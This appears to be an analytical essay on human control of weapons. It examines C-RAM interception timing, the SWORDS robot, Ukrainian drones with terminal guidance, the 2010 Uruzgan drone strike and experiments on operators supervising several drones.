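An interception begins when radars around the base detect an object in the air and start to track it. A computer combines their measurements and predicts the rest of the flight. A mortar shell has no engine and cannot steer, so a short stretch of its path is enough to calculate where it will land. The computer then ranks the threats, sets off the alarm and passes the data to the gun. Loudspeakers broadcast "incoming, incoming, incoming", and people on the base drop to the ground or run for a bunker.

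The gun fires only if the shell is going to land inside the area it defends. Retired Brigadier General Randall McIntire, who commanded Shank's task force, had to explain to officers on the ground why a gun had not fired at a shell that flew straight over it. When the gun does engage a shell, it fires hundreds of explosive 20-millimetre rounds. Those that miss self-destruct in the air, which reduces the danger to people below.

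An object's predicted impact point also largely shows whether it is hostile. An object falling on a ballistic path towards the middle of an American base is almost certainly hostile, whoever launched it, because very few friendly objects fly like a mortar shell. Patriot's software also judged objects partly by their flight path, but a jet descending to land can look like a missile descending to strike.

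### A time budget in seconds

Without air resistance, a shell fired at an angle θ over a distance R stays in the air for √(2R tan θ / g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Mortars fire at 45 degrees or more. For a mortar 3 kilometres away, the formula gives about 25 seconds at 45 degrees and 33 seconds at 60 degrees. People on the base have less time than that, because the radars first have to find the shell and establish its path.

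Captain Mike Harrison, who commanded a C-RAM warning battery, put the time people had to reach a bunker at 10 seconds, as quoted by Klevemann (2008), in *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*. Suppose that the alarm sounds 10 seconds before impact and that the gun's crew learns of the shell at the same moment. Several things then have to fit into those 10 seconds:

| Use of the time | Seconds | Basis |
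|---|---|---|
| The burst | 3.3 to 6.7 | Shank's figures of 250 to 500 rounds at 75 rounds a second |
| The bullets' flight to the shell | about 1 | Rough estimate for a target under a kilometre away |
| The shell's last 300 metres, by which time the gun should have hit it | about 2 | Speed of about 170 metres a second, from the same calculation as the flight time |
| What remains for a person | about 0 to 4 | 10 seconds minus the rest |

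The U.S. Army (2013) described a 300-round burst that lasted four seconds in a live-fire exercise. A burst of that length would fit within the time available and leave a person about three seconds.

The result depends on the starting assumption. If the crew sees the track a few seconds before the alarm sounds, its time to decide may double. A rocket fired from 15 kilometres away, like those that insurgents fired at the American base in Basra, also gives more warning than a nearby mortar. But even with generous assumptions, a person has time only to press a button for a target that the computer has already prepared, not to study the object and ask a superior before deciding.

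### Whether a person approves the shot

By the Army's own accounts, C-RAM had a human in the loop and Singer was wrong. Brabenec (2009), in *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors*, followed a class of sailors learning to run the guns in Iraq. Soldiers in an "engagement operations cell" watched the airspace and approved firing, and the sailors at the gun then took a last look to make sure the target was not a coalition aircraft. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, also described "a human operator certifying the target".

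He may still have been right about some bases at some times. Shank said that the gun could engage manually or automatically. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office covering 2006, called the crews' tactics and procedures ad hoc, and McIntire recalled that the Army and the Navy at first ran separate sites with different levels of success. Brabenec and Kenney also watched training in Oklahoma, where instructors teach the approved procedure. Most likely, the equipment could fire by itself, but the Army's normal procedure, at least by 2009, required a person's approval.

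By Shank's account, soldiers could sometimes respond faster by firing C-RAM manually than by leaving it on automatic, the reverse of the usual argument about speed. Early on, the system produced many false alarms, and in automatic use a second sensor had to confirm an attack. Soldiers who had studied where insurgents usually fired from could use that knowledge, which was not part of the radar data, to recognise a real attack from the first report and fire without waiting for confirmation.

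Such a person has to be alert, however. DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009) describes Private First Class Dustin Clark, a C-RAM operator in Iraq who had been on watch for six months. Nothing had happened for months when the alarm went off during a night shift, and he had seconds to react. His job resembled the one that worried the Army's air-defence commander after the Patriot shootdowns, in which long boredom is followed by a minute of panic.

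C-RAM also took over some of the decisions to hold fire. Michael Van Rassen, who directed the programme, said in *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) that the system had automatically aborted some engagements because its bullets might have endangered friendly aircraft. Holding fire is much safer to automate than firing, because a wrong decision to hold fire lets one shell through to a base where people have already heard the alarm, while a wrong decision to fire may bring down a helicopter.

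### What C-RAM hit and missed

C-RAM made its first interception in March 2006 and its hundredth in late March 2008. Between July 2005 and Rider's report, it also gave more than 1,500 local warnings. The ratio of interceptions to warnings, below 7 per cent, is a misleading measure of success because the test office's assessment found guns at only one of the seven bases with radars and alarms, and because a gun does not fire at shells that will land outside the area it defends.

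Klevemann gives a shoot-down rate of 60 to 70 per cent in tests but doesn't describe the test conditions. At that rate, if interceptions are independent, the guns would destroy all three shells in a salvo only 22 to 34 per cent of the time. Bases still needed bunkers. During the American withdrawal from Kabul in August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at the airport. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM shot down one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without doing harm. It is unclear whether the guns tried to hit the one that landed inside.

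Riki Ellison, who founded the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance to promote such systems, credits C-RAM with saving thousands of lives but gave no count. The Pentagon's test office judged it "very effective in reducing casualties", also without giving figures. Much of the benefit probably came from the warnings, since they reached far more bases than the guns did. Most of the public record comes from Army writers and officers who ran the programme, so it is better evidence of how crews were meant to work than of the mistakes they made.

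### SWORDS, a machine gun under remote control

SWORDS was an armed version of the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot made by the Massachusetts company Foster-Miller. A gun mount replaced the Talon's gripping arm. Singer explains that a soldier could flip two levers and lock in almost any weapon under 300 pounds, from a rifle to an anti-tank rocket launcher. The robot could not reload itself. Its operator had to stay within a mile or two, watched through five cameras, and sent commands by radio or fibre-optic wire.

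This arrangement helped the operator identify people. One soldier told Singer that through the cameras he could read name tags at 300 to 400 metres and see whether a rifle's safety catch was on. The operator could also wait, because he was risking the robot and not his life. A soldier who bursts into a dark room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a frightened family.

The Army sent three SWORDS robots, armed with light machine guns, to Iraq in 2007. Popular Mechanics reported in April 2008 that troops kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags and that they had not fired in combat. Used that way, they were little more than remote-controlled guns on tripods. Singer wrote in February 2009 that SWORDS had "been used for street patrols, reconnaissance, sniping, checkpoint security, and guarding observation posts", but the people who ran the programme described a much more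 modest role. His list may describe what the maker intended or what soldiers tried in exercises, but it is a poor guide to what the three robots did in Iraq.

The same magazine reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, had said the gun started to move when nobody meant it to. Other outlets turned this into a story about robots aiming at their own soldiers. Duane Gotvald, a deputy manager in the military's ground-robot office, then told Popular Mechanics that there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. He traced one to a loose wire and another to a broken solder joint, and said that engineers had since doubled up the wiring and the soldering.

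If Gotvald's account is right, no software chose a target, so the episode had nothing to do with autonomy. It does show that remote control alone does not guarantee human control, because the operator controls the gun only as long as the wiring works. An armed robot near friendly troops also has to meet a far higher standard than a bomb-disposal robot, whose arm can move unexpectedly without killing anyone.

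### Claymores on toy trucks, and the unarmed majority

Soldiers in Iraq had armed ground robots before SWORDS. Singer tells of a unit that fixed Claymore mines to its MARCBOTs, $5,000 robots that look like toy trucks with a camera on a mast. A Claymore sprays steel balls in one direction when somebody sets it off. When the soldiers thought insurgents were hiding in an alley, they sent in a MARCBOT, and if it found an ambush, they detonated the mine, destroying the robot too.

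Singer gives no date, unit or named witness for this, and says only that the MARCBOT "seems to have been" the first ground robot to draw blood. If the story is true, the soldiers strapped a mine to a scout robot and made every decision themselves, using the view from one small camera. The Army, by contrast, spent years certifying SWORDS and then kept it behind sandbags. The MARCBOT had less autonomy than C-RAM but was probably more dangerous to a civilian it came across in an alley.

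Nearly all the other ground robots in Iraq carried no weapon. Soldiers mostly wanted robots to approach bombs in their place. At the height of the insurgency in 2006, American forces faced almost 2,000 roadside bomb attacks a month, and these bombs caused 40 per cent of American troop deaths in the war. A bomb-disposal team went out on more than 600 calls in a typical tour. Foster-Miller had close to 2,000 Talons in the field by 2008, was repairing about 100 damaged ones a month, and ran a "robot hospital" in Baghdad. So there were hundreds of Talons for each SWORDS, although the two shared most of their parts.

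### Why a radio link invites jamming

A remote-controlled machine needs to receive commands from its operator and send back pictures from its camera, both by radio. An enemy can drown out the commands with noise on the same frequency, especially if his jammer is closer to the machine than the operator is, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If a drone's pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 / 100)², or 10,000, times stronger than the pilot's. Pilots can counter jamming with methods such as hopping between frequencies, but the signal from a jammer on the target gets stronger as the drone approaches. The pictures often fail at the same time, because trees or buildings block the drone's signal as it dives towards the target.

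Singer called the loop "the vulnerability to cut" and expected armies to make an exception for robots that had lost contact. But a machine that loses its link does not have to make decisions about force. Engineers can program a drone to land or fly home, and the PackBot, the Talon's main competitor, could already retrace its path to its starting point. Engineers can also make the link harder to cut, or let the machine finish an attack that a person has already ordered. The machine takes over the decision to use force only if it looks for a new target after losing contact.

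### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack

The war in Ukraine has tested Singer's prediction on a large scale. Both armies rely on first-person-view drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers into the target through video goggles, and both heavily jam each other's drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one cause, along with bad weather, technical faults and pilot error.

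Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of an attack, when the radio link is weakest. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what the marked patch of the image looks like, finds the same patch in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If the radio fails after that, the drone keeps flying towards the target.

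The pilot still finds the target, identifies it and decides to attack. The computer takes over the steering, which is closer to what the Norden bombsight did in the Second World War than to what Patriot did in 2003. But the pilot can no longer stop the attack once the link is gone. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to arrive, and if a child runs into the road in that time, nobody can turn it away. This is a loss compared with an unjammed drone, but not compared with older weapons. A mortar shell fired from three kilometres away is in the air for 25 seconds, and its crew cannot call it back.

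Image-tracking software follows a pattern of light and dark, so smoke, shadow or a similar object nearby can make it lose the target or drift to something else. Without a link, the pilot will not see this happen, and the drone may hit a different vehicle even though the pilot's decision was sound.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the best-known figures for how much such software improves accuracy. Her *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and about 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous guidance. At those rates, a hit takes five to ten manually flown drones, but only one or two guided ones.

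The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary drones got through, about twice Bondar's starting figure. The software multiplies the hit rate by anything from less than two to eight, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. The hit rate is also much higher for drones that have already locked on than for all launches, because it leaves out every drone that jamming or bad weather stopped earlier. Skilled crews may also have received the new equipment first.

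Publicity from manufacturers makes such drones seem more common than they were. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That is evidence of a large order, but not of how many kits flew or what they hit. Claims that a drone can search an area and choose its own victims call for even more caution, because a demonstration on a test range is weak evidence of how the drone would perform over a muddy field where both armies drive similar vehicles.

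Meanwhile, both armies also beat the jammers by replacing the radio with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unreels a hair-thin glass fibre that carries commands and pictures. Jammers cannot block this link, and the pilot keeps control until impact. The idea dates back to at least the 1980s, when, according to Singer, American ground robots trailed long fibre-optic wires that an enemy could have cut with scissors. The spool adds weight that could have gone to explosives, and the fibre can snag or break, but thousands of pilots accepted these drawbacks.

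Singer predicted more than a decade early that jamming would push armies towards more autonomy, and he was right. He was wrong to think that a broken link would lead straight to machines that decide for themselves to shoot. In the well-documented uses, engineers either let software steer for the last few seconds or restored the link. Letting the software choose targets would be a small technical step, because software that can follow a tank can be trained to look for one. But it would replace the pilot's judgment about what to attack, and jamming alone would not justify that if a cable could keep the pilot connected.

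### What made delegation acceptable

The answers to the five questions differ between the three weapons, though each weapon relies on a machine at the moment of attack.

| | C-RAM | SWORDS | Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what finds the target? | Radars | The operator, through cameras | The pilot or another observer, usually by video |
| Who or what identifies it? | The computer, from its path, with a quick human check under Army procedure | The operator | The pilot |
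| Who or what decides to fire? | A person who approves a prepared target, or the system in automatic use | The operator | The pilot |
| Who or what fires? | The gun | The operator, by remote control | The drone steers itself into the target |
| Who could stop it? | The crew, for a few seconds, or the system if an aircraft is in the way | The operator, if the link and wiring work | The pilot until the link fails, then nobody |

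The type of target matters most. C-RAM shoots at incoming shells and rockets, which have no rights and cannot surrender. SWORDS would have shot at people, and its operator had to work out who they were. A man with a rifle in Baghdad might have been an insurgent, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his door, and calculating his path would not have shown which.

Lack of time gave the Army a reason to automate C-RAM, but it justified letting the machine decide to fire at a shell only because shells were also easy to identify. SWORDS operators usually had less need to hurry, since the enemy could destroy only a robot.

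The surroundings also differed. C-RAM's guns stayed in one place and fired self-destructing rounds upwards, over bases whose air traffic the Army could monitor. SWORDS would have moved among houses, firing bullets that can go through walls. For C-RAM, failing to fire is usually the worse error, because soldiers may die, whereas a needless burst usually wastes a few hundred rounds. A needless burst from SWORDS may kill a family, which is worse than letting an enemy escape by failing to fire.

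These conditions depend as much on the situation as on the gun, and they can change. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter drone role against Iranian drone attack* describes C-RAM defending the American embassy in Baghdad, a dense city, against drones in 2026. A drone can turn, hover and change its destination, so its path reveals much less about its purpose than a mortar shell's does. It may also look like a friendly drone on radar. The guns must still fire within seconds, but an operator deciding whether to approve a shot at a drone has a harder decision than Clark had on his night shift.

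## Drone strikes in Afghanistan in which people made every decision

The promise to keep a human in the loop rests partly on the idea that human approval protects civilians. An attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010 challenges that idea. The crew of a Predator, which is remote-controlled like SWORDS, watched three vehicles for more than three hours. People did all the identifying, and an Army captain gave the order. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians.

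### What remote operation was supposed to improve

A year before the attack, Singer described what people hoped remote operation would bring. One hope was that operators would have more time to decide. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told him that Israeli drones in the 2006 Lebanon war could circle over a possible target for minutes or hours while their crews chose what to strike, whereas a jet pilot had seconds. Another hope was that operators would be free from fear, since a drone operator, like a SWORDS operator, risks only the machine and does not see his friends die beside him.

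Finally, people hoped drones would give them a better view of targets. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO kept its planes above 15,000 feet to protect the pilots, and from that height pilots bombed a convoy of refugee buses they mistook for Serbian tanks. Singer thought that flying lower or having a drone's camera might have prevented this.

The Americans who watched the convoy in Uruzgan had three advantages: the vehicles were slow, the drone crew was in Nevada, and a Predator's camera could read a licence plate from two miles up, according to soldiers who spoke to Singer.

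### The people behind one Predator

In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on his blog Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the attack from the Army's investigation file. He writes that a crew at Kandahar Air Field launched the drone and then handed it to a second crew at Creech Air Force Base, 35 miles outside Las Vegas. The drone's link to Creech ran by satellite to Germany and then by cable under the Atlantic.

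At Creech, the pilot flew the aircraft and talked on the radio. A sensor operator beside him aimed the cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator handled typed messages. Many of these were text-chat reports from image analysts called screeners, who watched the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida. The pilot passed what they reported on to Afghanistan by radio.

The pilot's contact on the ground was a joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft for the troops there. He was in the village of Khod with the ground force commander, a Special Forces captain who had the authority to order an attack but could not see the vehicles.

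### From "bad" vehicles to an attack

The captain's team had landed near Khod at 3 a.m. with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather against them. The crew of an AC-130, a large aircraft armed with guns, spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, heading toward the team.

*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a study for the disarmament group Article 36, draws attention to the controller's first response, which was to call the vehicles "bad" and say the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage." Nobody had seen a weapon, and the vehicles' only connection to the radio calls was being in the same area.

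The rules of engagement allowed an attack in self-defence if the vehicles showed hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. They also required positive identification, a "reasonable certainty" that the vehicles were a legitimate military target. The controller first wanted the AC-130 to fire in front of the vehicles to stop them. Its crew suggested that the Predator, which had a better camera, look first. He agreed and said the team would really like to destroy the trucks. The Predator crew therefore arrived with the job of finding weapons.

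The table tracks the reports of weapons and children, and all times are local. It draws on Holder's extracts from the crew transcript and on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a later part of Gregory's reconstruction. The last row comes from an account of the strike that the blog Dead Wild Roses (2015) reposted.

| Time | What somebody reported | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|
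| 05:34 | Screeners see a "possible weapon" on a man in the pickup. | The pilot passes on a possible rifle. Two minutes later, a headquarters log has the Predator's video positively identifying 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". |
| 05:36 to 05:38 | Screeners see at least one child near an SUV, then two. | The crew argue with the call. The pilot reports "two possible children". |
| 05:41 | The crew think they see a scuffle. | The pilot reports the possible use of human shields without asking the screeners. |
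| About 06:20 | Crew and screeners identify rifles while the passengers pray. Screeners also see an adolescent. | The controller hears that the weapons are confirmed. The sensor operator remarks that teenagers can fight. |
| 07:38 | Screeners count 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. | The controller asks whether these are teenagers or toddlers. The crew settle on adolescents, and a screener agrees. |
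| Before the attack | The helicopter crews hear of 21 men and at least three weapons. | Nobody tells them about adolescents or children. |

The crew were more willing to doubt that children were present than that the men were armed. The pilot later told investigators that the crew said "possible" whenever they were unsure of a screener's call, which is a sensible habit. But during the flight he complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. When the crew could not find weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes, so not seeing a rifle never counted in the passengers' favour.

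The description changed from children to adolescents in about two minutes, though nothing on the ground had changed. The controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, which is true, but nobody had reported that these children had weapons.

After the prayer stop the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller and the pilot discussed whether the convoy might be circling round to attack or might be leaving, but neither suggested that it might be civilian. The convoy was about seven miles from the captain when it was attacked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Holder gives a similar distance, 12 kilometres, in one passage but 21 kilometres in another. The vehicles rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour on those tracks, so even if they had turned round at once, they would have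 needed more than 40 minutes to reach Khod. American rules were broad enough to count this as an imminent threat, because they stated that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets on the captain's order. The Predator did not fire. The helicopter crew stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children. The watchers reported women within six minutes of the attack and children within 25 minutes.

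Everyone in the vehicles was an unarmed civilian. Most were Hazaras, whom the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Village elders named 23 dead, while American investigators identified 15 or 16. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives "up to 23" dead and 12 injured. The Army made 23 payments to families of the dead, which makes the higher count more likely, though Gregory considers the number unsettled.

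### Who had the authority and who had the information

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the Army, put much of the blame on the Predator crew. He concluded that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians and that their eagerness to use force had skewed their reports. He wrote that the captain had shown "tactical patience" by waiting for hours, but that the crew and two command posts had wasted that time.

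One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed inclined to confirm the target, and 13 where they altered the screeners' assessments. The crew's squadron commander answered that the grumbling was private and never affected what the pilot said on the radio. He added that the controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the crew arrived.

The pilot twice told the controller about two possible children, which weakens McHale's charge that the crew failed to pass on the screeners' assessments. But he changed the wording, and his report of human shields was a guess. The controller, whom McHale praised as the most mature voice on the radio, then helped recast the children as potential fighters. He said he would tell the captain, but it is unclear what the captain understood, since McHale found that the crew had led the captain to believe the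 vehicles held only armed insurgents.

The evidence also makes the crew look worse because it records them more fully than the others. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), published for the Los Angeles Times, includes everything the crew said to one another at Creech, but only what the others said to them by radio. If a microphone had been running in Khod, the controller and the captain might look no better than the crew. The Pentagon has not released the Predator's video, and the file contains no interview with the sensor operator.

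The headquarters at Kandahar could have corrected the captain. It had the Predator's video on a giant screen, but the officer in charge that night had been in the job for three weeks. Three officers senior to him were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. Nobody consulted the military lawyers at Kandahar or Bagram.

A request for help also changed on its way through the headquarters. The captain asked for aircraft as a precaution, using a term that Special Forces used when they expected a fight. The helicopter crews were told that troops were already in contact with the enemy. They took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons were closing in on Americans.

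The captain had the authority to attack but could not see the target. The screeners had the best information about the children but no authority, and their words reached him through two other people. The helicopter crews who fired knew the least.

People are therefore the answer to all five questions. The AC-130's crew found the vehicles. The controller, the Predator crew and the captain identified them as Taliban, despite the screeners' reports. The captain decided to fire, and the helicopter crews fired. For more than three hours, the captain could have called off the attack. The controller could have objected, and someone could have woken a senior officer at Kandahar, who could have stepped in.

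McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, although he thought the strike went against the intent of orders that General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, had issued to limit civilian deaths. This is central to Holder's argument. He thinks the Americans treated the rules as a list of things to find (weapons, adult men, threatening movement) and became so absorbed in the search that they never asked who the passengers were. The transcript supports him well on this strike. He concedes that one case cannot show how common the habit is, and that no comparable record of a drone operation is public.

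McChrystal reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. He also ordered training for command posts and standard terminology for use under stress. In November 2011 a later commander, General John Allen, told his forces to presume that every Afghan was a civilian unless otherwise apparent, the opposite of the presumption in Uruzgan.

### Whether distance makes killing easier

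Alongside his hopes, Singer raises the worry that fighting from a distance could weaken soldiers' restraint. The Army psychologist Dave Grossman argued in *On Killing* (1995) that distance makes killing easier and atrocities more likely. Keith Shurtleff, an Army chaplain who taught ethics, feared that soldiers who see the enemy as "blips on a screen" will lose the restraint that the horror of war provides. Singer also describes "doubling", in which an otherwise decent person forms a second self that does things the first never would. An Air Force officer who had led a Predator operation told him that crews could forget there were real people at both ends.

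Some of the talk at Creech fits this. As the vehicles struggled across a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. But soldiers in close combat can talk that way too, so the remark is weak evidence about the effect of distance.

A better test is to compare people at different distances from the same convoy. The screeners in Florida were as far away as the crew in Nevada and watched the same video, yet they kept reporting children. The controller was only a few miles from the vehicles and had judged them hostile before the Predator arrived. The screeners differed from the others in their job, which was to describe the picture, while the crew and the controller were looking for grounds to attack. The main screener, a contractor, also said she had to be completely sure of a call because a complaint from the Air Force could reach her employer.

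In an earlier case, in September 2009, the Taliban hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, and villagers gathered to take the fuel. The pilots of two American F-15s saw the crowd and offered to scare it off by flying low. A German commander, whose garrison was 10 kilometres away, overruled them and ordered the strike, claiming self-defence. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 60 to more than 140. The pilots were overhead in manned jets and had doubts, but their doubts did not prevent the strike because the commander on the ground had the authority to order it.

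Distance affected what people could see. The helicopter crew noticed the bright clothing, which hours of video had not revealed. The Predator crew were safe, but they took on the fear of the soldiers they were protecting. The captain's second-in-command told McHale that the sense of a coming attack "kept on building, and building, and building." The hope that remote crews would act without fear did not account for missions like this one, in which crews protect soldiers in danger. Special Forces were especially likely to need help from the air because they worked in small, lightly armed groups, a point that Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) takes from Human Rights Watch.

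Distance is a poor explanation of this attack, because people at the same distance behaved differently. This does not refute Grossman, whose claim is about tendencies across many people.

### Drones and manned aircraft compared

A single strike cannot show whether drones are more dangerous to civilians than other aircraft. The best-known comparison is by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research group close to the US military. He had access to classified records of air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and the civilian casualties they caused. Ackerman (2013) reported in the Guardian article *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* that drone strikes had caused 10 times more civilian casualties than strikes by manned fighters.

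That wording could mean ten times as many casualties in total or per strike. Gregory writes that drones were ten times more *likely* to cause civilian casualties, and the number of weapons used suggests that he is right. In 2010 and 2011, drones released only about 5.4 per cent of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan, or one for every 17 from conventional aircraft. To cause ten times the total harm, each drone weapon would have had to do about 170 times as much harm as one from a conventional aircraft, which is very hard to believe.

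On the more plausible reading, if each weapon counts as one strike of equal size, manned aircraft would still have caused most of the civilian casualties, and drones a little over a third (10 / (10 + 17.4)).

A tenfold gap is large, and Lewis was working for the military, which had no obvious reason to want this result. But there are several reasons for caution:

- **Different missions.** Crews may have used drones against harder targets, such as men in villages, and jets against fighters in open country. A fair test would compare strikes on similar targets, and the published result does not show that Lewis could do this.
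- **Small numbers.** Drones released fewer than 300 weapons a year, so a few bad strikes could change the ratio a good deal.
- **Missing casualties.** The first assessments after a strike sometimes recorded no civilian harm where people who later visited the site found some, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. If investigators visited the sites of one kind of strike more often, the comparison would be skewed.
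- **An unusual year.** General David Petraeus reversed McChrystal's limits on airstrikes during this period, and the rate of missions nearly doubled, as Kelly, in *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*, notes. This affected both kinds of aircraft, so it explains the gap only if it affected drones more.

Outsiders cannot check most of these points, because the data are classified. Sorting strikes by the aircraft that fired can also hide a drone's role. Uruzgan, which happened before Lewis's period, would have been listed as a helicopter attack even though the Predator's video and its crew's reports led to it.

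Other evidence favours drones, though none of it makes the same kind of comparison. Garlasco saw Israeli crews use their extra time to choose targets carefully. In 2010 human rights groups told the Los Angeles Times that Air Force Predators in Afghanistan rarely fired on civilians directly and more often supplied intelligence for attacks by others. This is compatible with Lewis's result, because drones fired so rarely that even a high rate of civilian harm per strike would produce few cases. Manned aircraft also caused some of the war's worst disasters. In May 2009, F-18s and a B-1 bomber killed at least 26 civilians, and perhaps 147, near the village of Granai.

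Critics of drones also cite documents leaked by Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst. According to Common Dreams (2021), the documents show that nearly 90 per cent of the people killed in one five-month drone operation were not the intended targets. The figure does not measure civilian deaths, because the unintended victims may include other fighters as well as civilians. It also comes without a comparable figure for jets.

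The rules for using aircraft may matter as much as the type of aircraft. Gregory cites a study by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro of the year after McChrystal tightened the rules in July 2009. They found that airstrike deaths dropped by over 33 per cent, while the total of civilian casualties blamed on the Americans and their allies was 28 per cent lower. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but these declines did not require a change of aircraft.

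### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal, a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. This time the shot came from the drone itself. The Intercept (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the laws of war. His main findings included error and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The same tendency appears throughout the Uruzgan transcript, and it resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that experts suspected on the Vincennes.

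Surveillance video from Kabul showed at least one child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but the strike went ahead. Said thought this would have been easy to miss in real time, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Droned Out*. He recommended no disciplinary action. In Uruzgan, the screeners had seen and reported the children, but others argued the reports down.

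### What a machine would have changed

Human approval did not protect the civilians in either attack, so requiring it is not enough. But these failures do not show that a machine would have done better. People made every decision, so the attacks cannot be used to test the roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could behave better than soldiers. A program looking for rifles in Uruzgan would have had the same video in which trained analysts saw rifles that did not exist. It might also have started from the same intercepted radio calls and the same suspicion of anyone driving at night.

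Adding more human checks may not solve the problem either. The screeners' unit in Florida had two people in every position that morning, but this didn't change what happened to its reports afterwards. After a later drone strike killed American troops, the Los Angeles Times noted in *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* that extra analysts can slow a decision when soldiers' lives are at risk.

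In Uruzgan, a rule to suspend an attack until someone has resolved any report of a child would have applied from 05:36, more than three hours before the helicopters fired. A captain could have followed this rule as well as a computer could. In Kabul, the same rule would have had no effect unless a person or program had spotted the child within two minutes.

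## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

The Predator over Uruzgan occupied three people in Nevada and a team of image analysts in Florida. Armed forces would like to put one person in charge of several machines instead, as in the US Army's plan for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots. In 2009 Singer doubted that people could manage this, writing that performance falls by an average of 50 per cent when one operator controls two drones instead of one. He also quoted a NATO study that called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious".

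### Adding a second drone

Singer names no source for the 50 per cent, but it may come from an experiment that the University of Illinois ran under an Army contract. At the time, a team of four operated each of the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones. The Army wanted one person to fly the aircraft and work the camera, and eventually to do this for several drones at once. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested how student pilots coped with two drones, or UAVs. They report 36 pilots in the methods section but 24 in the abstract.

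Each pilot flew one simulated mission with a single drone and another with two. On every leg, the pilot had to fly to a building and report on the tanks or helicopters around it, look out for a camouflaged bunker on the way, and watch four gauges for faults. One group steered by hand and read everything on screen. Another also steered by hand but heard the instructions and fault alarms. The last group had an autopilot.

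| Result with one drone → with two | By hand | By hand, with sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| Correct reports on the bunkers found | 79% → 77% | 75% → 71% | 89% → 90% |
| Faults noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a fault, in seconds | 7.2 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 11.2 |

None of these scores halved. The number of bunkers found fell most in the group with sound, by 38 per cent, and least in the group with the autopilot, by 14 per cent. The result closest to Singer's figure is a 52 per cent rise in the time the first group took to notice a fault, but that is one measure in one group. If this is the experiment he had in mind, his average overstates the loss.

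When pilots flew two drones instead of one, they mainly got worse at noticing things. They stopped searching for things that might or might not be there, which in a real war could include civilians. They still kept both drones on course and reported on the main buildings about as well as with one drone. Once they had found a bunker and zoomed in, they also described it about as accurately.

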